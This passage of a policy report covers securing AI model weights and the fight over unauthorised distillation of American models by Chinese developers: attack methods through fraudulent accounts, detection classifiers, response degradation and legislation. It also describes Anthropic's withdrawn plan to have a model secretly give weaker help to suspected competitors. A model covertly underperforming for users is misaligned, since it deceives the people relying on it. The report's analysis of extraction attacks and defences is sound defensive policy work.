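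Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund. Having a framework is weak evidence that a company is secure. RAND found in 2024 that existing frameworks often specified which attackers a company should withstand, but had no concrete plans for doing so. The draft level 5 standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their contributions show that leading companies take the problem seriously, but not that they meet the standard.

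RAND notes that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download. Developers that publish their weights, including most of the leading Chinese ones, therefore have weights to protect only before publication or when they keep a model closed. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights.

### What high security costs

Each security level is much more burdensome than the last. RAND expects level 4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than level 3. At level 5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

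Under the draft standard, researchers would have to test and sign every program before it could run next to the weights, and quarantine new data until software and people had screened it. They couldn't bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones into secure areas. Anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort.

A cap on how fast data can leave a data centre might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights, so a cap that delays a thief by 26 days could delay each exchange by just as long. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff could carry encrypted drives between the sites, perhaps once a day, but they call this speculative.

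Strict vetting would shrink the pool of people who can work on the best models. It could also conflict with another of Lohn's recommendations, that the United States attract and keep more foreign researchers. Many of the top researchers at American institutions studied in China, so rules excluding people because of their background would keep out many of the best researchers.

Level 5 security conflicts most with how AI companies earn money. They give huge numbers of customers access to their models over the internet, and a level 5 network has no connection to the internet. RAND wrote that companies would need new hardware before they could serve customers at that level. Until then, a company that wanted to sell access to a model protected at level 5 would have to move a copy somewhere less secure. The strictest measures therefore suit models that a company uses only for its own research,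 which is the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

Companies have to invest in some protections long before they benefit from them, because secure buildings take years to plan and chip makers need years to add security features. A company that waits until it has a model worth stealing won't have these protections in time.

### Should the government set a standard?

Lohn argued in his April testimony that AI companies should have to meet a federal security standard more specific than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements he described as generic. He would exempt small firms by using SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, since companies above them can afford to comply.

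Lohn suggests using an agency's existing powers if Congress won't pass a law. The Transportation Security Administration issued mandatory cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways, and kept them in force under both Biden and Trump. CISA has a similar role for information technology, so it might be able to order AI companies to adopt certain security measures, or at least to report breaches. Lohn is not certain that it could, and he says layoffs have left the agency short of staff. He also wants Congress to demand security assurances from AI companies before helping them with energy, finance or lighter regulation.

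The best argument against mandates is that nobody knows exactly what to require. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can lead a company to focus on a fixed list instead of its own weak points. Its experts disagreed about which measures matter most, and RAND expected advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. A detailed rule could soon be out of date, and a requirement to reach level 5 might be impossible to meet. A mandate would also slow American developers but not Chinese ones, though Anthropic would no longer have to worry about falling behind careless American rivals.

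The government could also help without imposing requirements. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second. Gekker and colleagues also propose public funding for protections that companies can't justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations, including one for more auditing.

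These objections are strongest against a mandate for levels 4 and 5. They are much weaker against a mandate for levels 1 and 2, which the experts agreed on, or for the core of level 3, which they would have changed only slightly. A mandate limited to those measures would make theft harder for criminals and for insiders like Ding, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese intelligence agency that had made stealing a model its top priority.

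Requiring developers to report thefts would cost even less. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a June proposal for a federal law, counts any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Requiring developers to report every such incident would close the gap in current state laws.

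## Can unauthorised distillation be stopped?

American companies can make unauthorised distillation slower and more expensive, but they probably can't stop it while they sell their best models to the public. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot said in November that safeguards had slowed the company's work. Moonshot had reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the anonymous account is right, defences that protect one company's models can lead distillers to copy a competitor's instead.

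### Why weight security doesn't help

The measures that protect model weights keep people from copying a company's files, but a distiller doesn't need the files. As Lohn explained in his April testimony, distillation extracts a model's knowledge through its normal operation. The distiller asks the model questions as any other customer would, but uses the answers to train another model.

Security measures that protect model weights, such as limits on outgoing data, do little to stop distillation. The 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 come to about 16 gigabytes of text. A 10-megabit-per-second link that would take 26 days to transmit stolen weights would transmit that text in under four hours. The company also can't block the text, because it sells that output to customers.

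A single request may also look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### Finding the customers who distil

One defence is to check who the customers are. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because these were the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders now have to prove more about themselves too. Chinese developers get round such checks by using resellers or by buying conversations that other people have had with the models. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated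 distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers buying conversations especially hard to stop.

Companies therefore also look at what accounts do. Anthropic has built programs called classifiers that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, as well as tools that look for coordination between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent their requests in identical patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for use that is unusually heavy for the subscription.

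Evidence of coordination is valuable because testing accounts individually would flag too many honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts are distilling, and a test catches 95 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. The company would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If it also required a second sign, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag about 900 distillers and only 100 honest customers. In practice the two signs would be correlated, so the improvement would be smaller.

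Anthropic's own figures suggest that detection often comes late or misses a lot. Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba in its June letter and 151 million in its September report. Either Alibaba carried on after Anthropic had found the campaign, or the first count had missed most of it.

Companies might catch campaigns earlier by sharing information, since a developer that spreads its requests over several providers may not stand out to any of them. The agencies recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and API resellers compare what they see. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun doing this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety. Even so, Moonshot has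 reportedly turned to Google's models.

### Hiding the reasoning

Chinese developers have recovered some of the reasoning traces that American companies hide, so Anthropic has added further restrictions. A program that uses Claude normally resends the whole conversation with each request, and can edit the earlier turns first. A change called "preserved thinking" limits such edits (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic also restricts transferring sessions and reasoning from its more advanced models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

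Honest customers are affected too, because many programs edit earlier turns for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, inserting a reminder or changing the tools the model can use. Anthropic warns on its support site that these programs may need adjustment.

The main evidence that the newer safeguards work is one anonymous source's claim that they helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Z.ai has still kept improving its models. GLM-5.4 followed in November. According to the Business Times, it reuses a 750-billion-parameter model that the company already had, and Z.ai credits a change in design for performance on a par with models three or four times as large.

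### Answers that teach less

NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. A capable model's answers can make poor training data. Answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did in the OpenThoughts programming experiments, though Microsoft presumably hadn't intended this.

It is harder to produce this effect on purpose without harming customers. One approach is to change how the model chooses each token. If the model would normally choose a token with probability p, the company makes the new probability proportional to:

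p × e^(λh)

Here h is an estimate of how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets the strength of the protection. As λ rises, the student should learn less, but the company's model also chooses more tokens to which it assigns low probability, so customers get worse answers. The company has to estimate h with its own student model, and the distiller's model may learn differently.

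Anthropic said in February that it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making the service worse for honest customers. It did not publish measurements of either effect.

Anthropic has tried secretly weakening answers for a different purpose, and it went badly. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it announced hidden safeguards against customers who used the model to develop competing AI, although its safeguards against distillation were visible. Fable would help less effectively with such requests instead of refusing them, for example because Anthropic's system had modified the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

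Within days the company apologised and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the explanation Willison quotes, Anthropic said visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen hidden ones because it could release them quickly and aim them narrowly, with very few false alarms, but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff".

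Three months later, the agencies recommended something similar to what Anthropic had apologised for. The proposal targets distillers, but companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. That customer may rely on a subtly worse answer, whereas after a refusal they can complain or use another model.

### Withholding the best models

The most reliable defence is not to sell the model. Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with only about 40 organisations in the United States and Britain, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, and has seen no attempt to distil it. But in April Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

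Withholding a model also means giving up sales and makes theft more attractive. The benefit may last only months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's quick progress in hacking shows.

### What the law covers

Unauthorised distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use, but it may not break any law. Lohn finds it uncertain whether the practice violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or counts as economic espionage.

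Each law is hard to apply to distillation. Computer-fraud law targets unauthorised use of a computer, but a distiller with a paid account has some authorisation, even if it lied to get the account. A copyright claim requires a protected work, and it is doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in a model's answers. Economic espionage requires a trade secret, but the company sends the answers to its customers, though hidden reasoning traces would make a stronger case. Fudan University notes that no clear precedent settles whether training on a competitor's answers infringes intellectual property.

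A claim for breach of contract would be simpler, but a developer that bought access through a reseller may never have agreed to the terms in its own name. An American court would also have trouble making a company in China pay.

Current export controls don't solve the problem either. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," said Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend the controls to technology that foreigners use through the cloud, if that use could seriously endanger national security. It was still in committee in June 2026.

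### Washington's response

The White House has so far focused more on helping American companies than on punishing distillers. In a memo of 23 April 2026, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns, though he accepted that ordinary distillation is a legitimate part of AI development. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. He said only that the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

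The main bill in Congress, H.R. 8283, goes further. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed American models. Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The government could then freeze the attackers' assets or add the attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

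Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, the day before the White House memo. The committee vote was 43 to 0, but the full House has yet to pass the bill, according to The Lobby (2026), a website that tracks legislation. Lohn thinks the bill may be too weak to do what its title says, though it would help make the practice explicitly illicit.

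Critics consider the bill too broad, 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time, so a private company could in effect change what the government punishes. The critics want the bill to apply only where there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company on the list, and to protect open-source development and safety research. A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance against distillation, according to Johnson.

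The administration doesn't need a new law to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, but it has held back. A panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of June, the administration had held off adding them to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over models built on "theft". But Zhou writes that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation.

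The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres is the strongest recent measure against the same companies. It limits the computing power they can rent, which they need to train a better model on the answers they collect, but it doesn't restrict the collection.

### Talks with Beijing

Diplomacy has produced little on distillation. The July talks in Chengdu ended without concrete Chinese commitments. The State Department has asked its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with other governments, according to a cable that Reuters saw and Fudan University described. Martindale reports that in September, after the agencies published their advisory, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

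Presidents Trump and Xi have since made some progress on other AI questions. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. The Commerce Department's rule on data centres took effect the same day as the meeting.

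Sanctions over distillation could put this cooperation at risk. The decision to hold back on the Entity List suggests that the administration takes that risk seriously.

### The case against a crackdown

A broad crackdown could hurt American developers of open models, as Nathan Lambert warned in May in his essay *The Distillation Panic*. Olmo 3 and Inkling, for example, were trained partly on the outputs of other companies' models. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that requiring American companies to make all their models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else. He also thinks a ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

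Another objection is that the companies that are complaining built their own models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that authors had brought over about 7 million pirated books. After the company accused the Chinese developers in February, Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Musk owns a competitor of Anthropic, but the objection deserves an answer.

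Before Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit, a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead. It treated the training and the way Anthropic got the books as separate questions. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies could defend training on Claude's answers but still be at fault for using fraudulent accounts to get them. Anthropic can't consistently treat learning from other people's text as theft in itself, but it can object to the fraud.

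Fudan University adds that American companies use Chinese models too. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found the name in the model's responses. Cursor wasn't open about it, but this isn't equivalent to using fraudulent accounts, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Alpaca and Vicuna are a better comparison, because researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained them on output from OpenAI's models in 2023.

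Fudan University also predicts that a crackdown would backfire. It expects Chinese developers to have less access to good synthetic data and higher costs late in training in the short term, but to invest more in their own research in the longer term. As a Chinese university, Fudan has an interest in playing down the value of American help, but Beren Millidge and Kevin Xu also think developers could replace distillation.

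### The case for action

Supporters of action argue first that companies may have less reason to pay for the next advance if competitors can cheaply copy abilities that cost billions of dollars to develop. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report from April recommended higher civil and criminal penalties, because companies that expect only delays or manageable fines will treat violations as a cost of doing business.

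Anthropic also argues that distillation is dangerous because the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The evidence is mixed. After distillation, the Shanghai team's student model did worse on one safety test but slightly better on another. Developers can add safeguards to a student model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them, whether or not its maker used distillation.

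Fedasiuk makes the most persuasive proposal, which is that the United States sanction Chinese companies for industrial-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself. He believes the government already has the legal powers to do this. He accepts that Chinese companies do serious research of their own and that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow their progress but not end it. His approach would protect American developers who distil openly, and it answers much of the complaint about double standards.

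It would not cover every way of obtaining the answers, since a developer that bought other people's conversations might not have defrauded anyone. The government would also have to show which company was behind the fraudulent accounts. Publishing a summary of the evidence in each case, as critics of the House bill suggest, would make sanctions easier to defend, but it could help distillers avoid detection.
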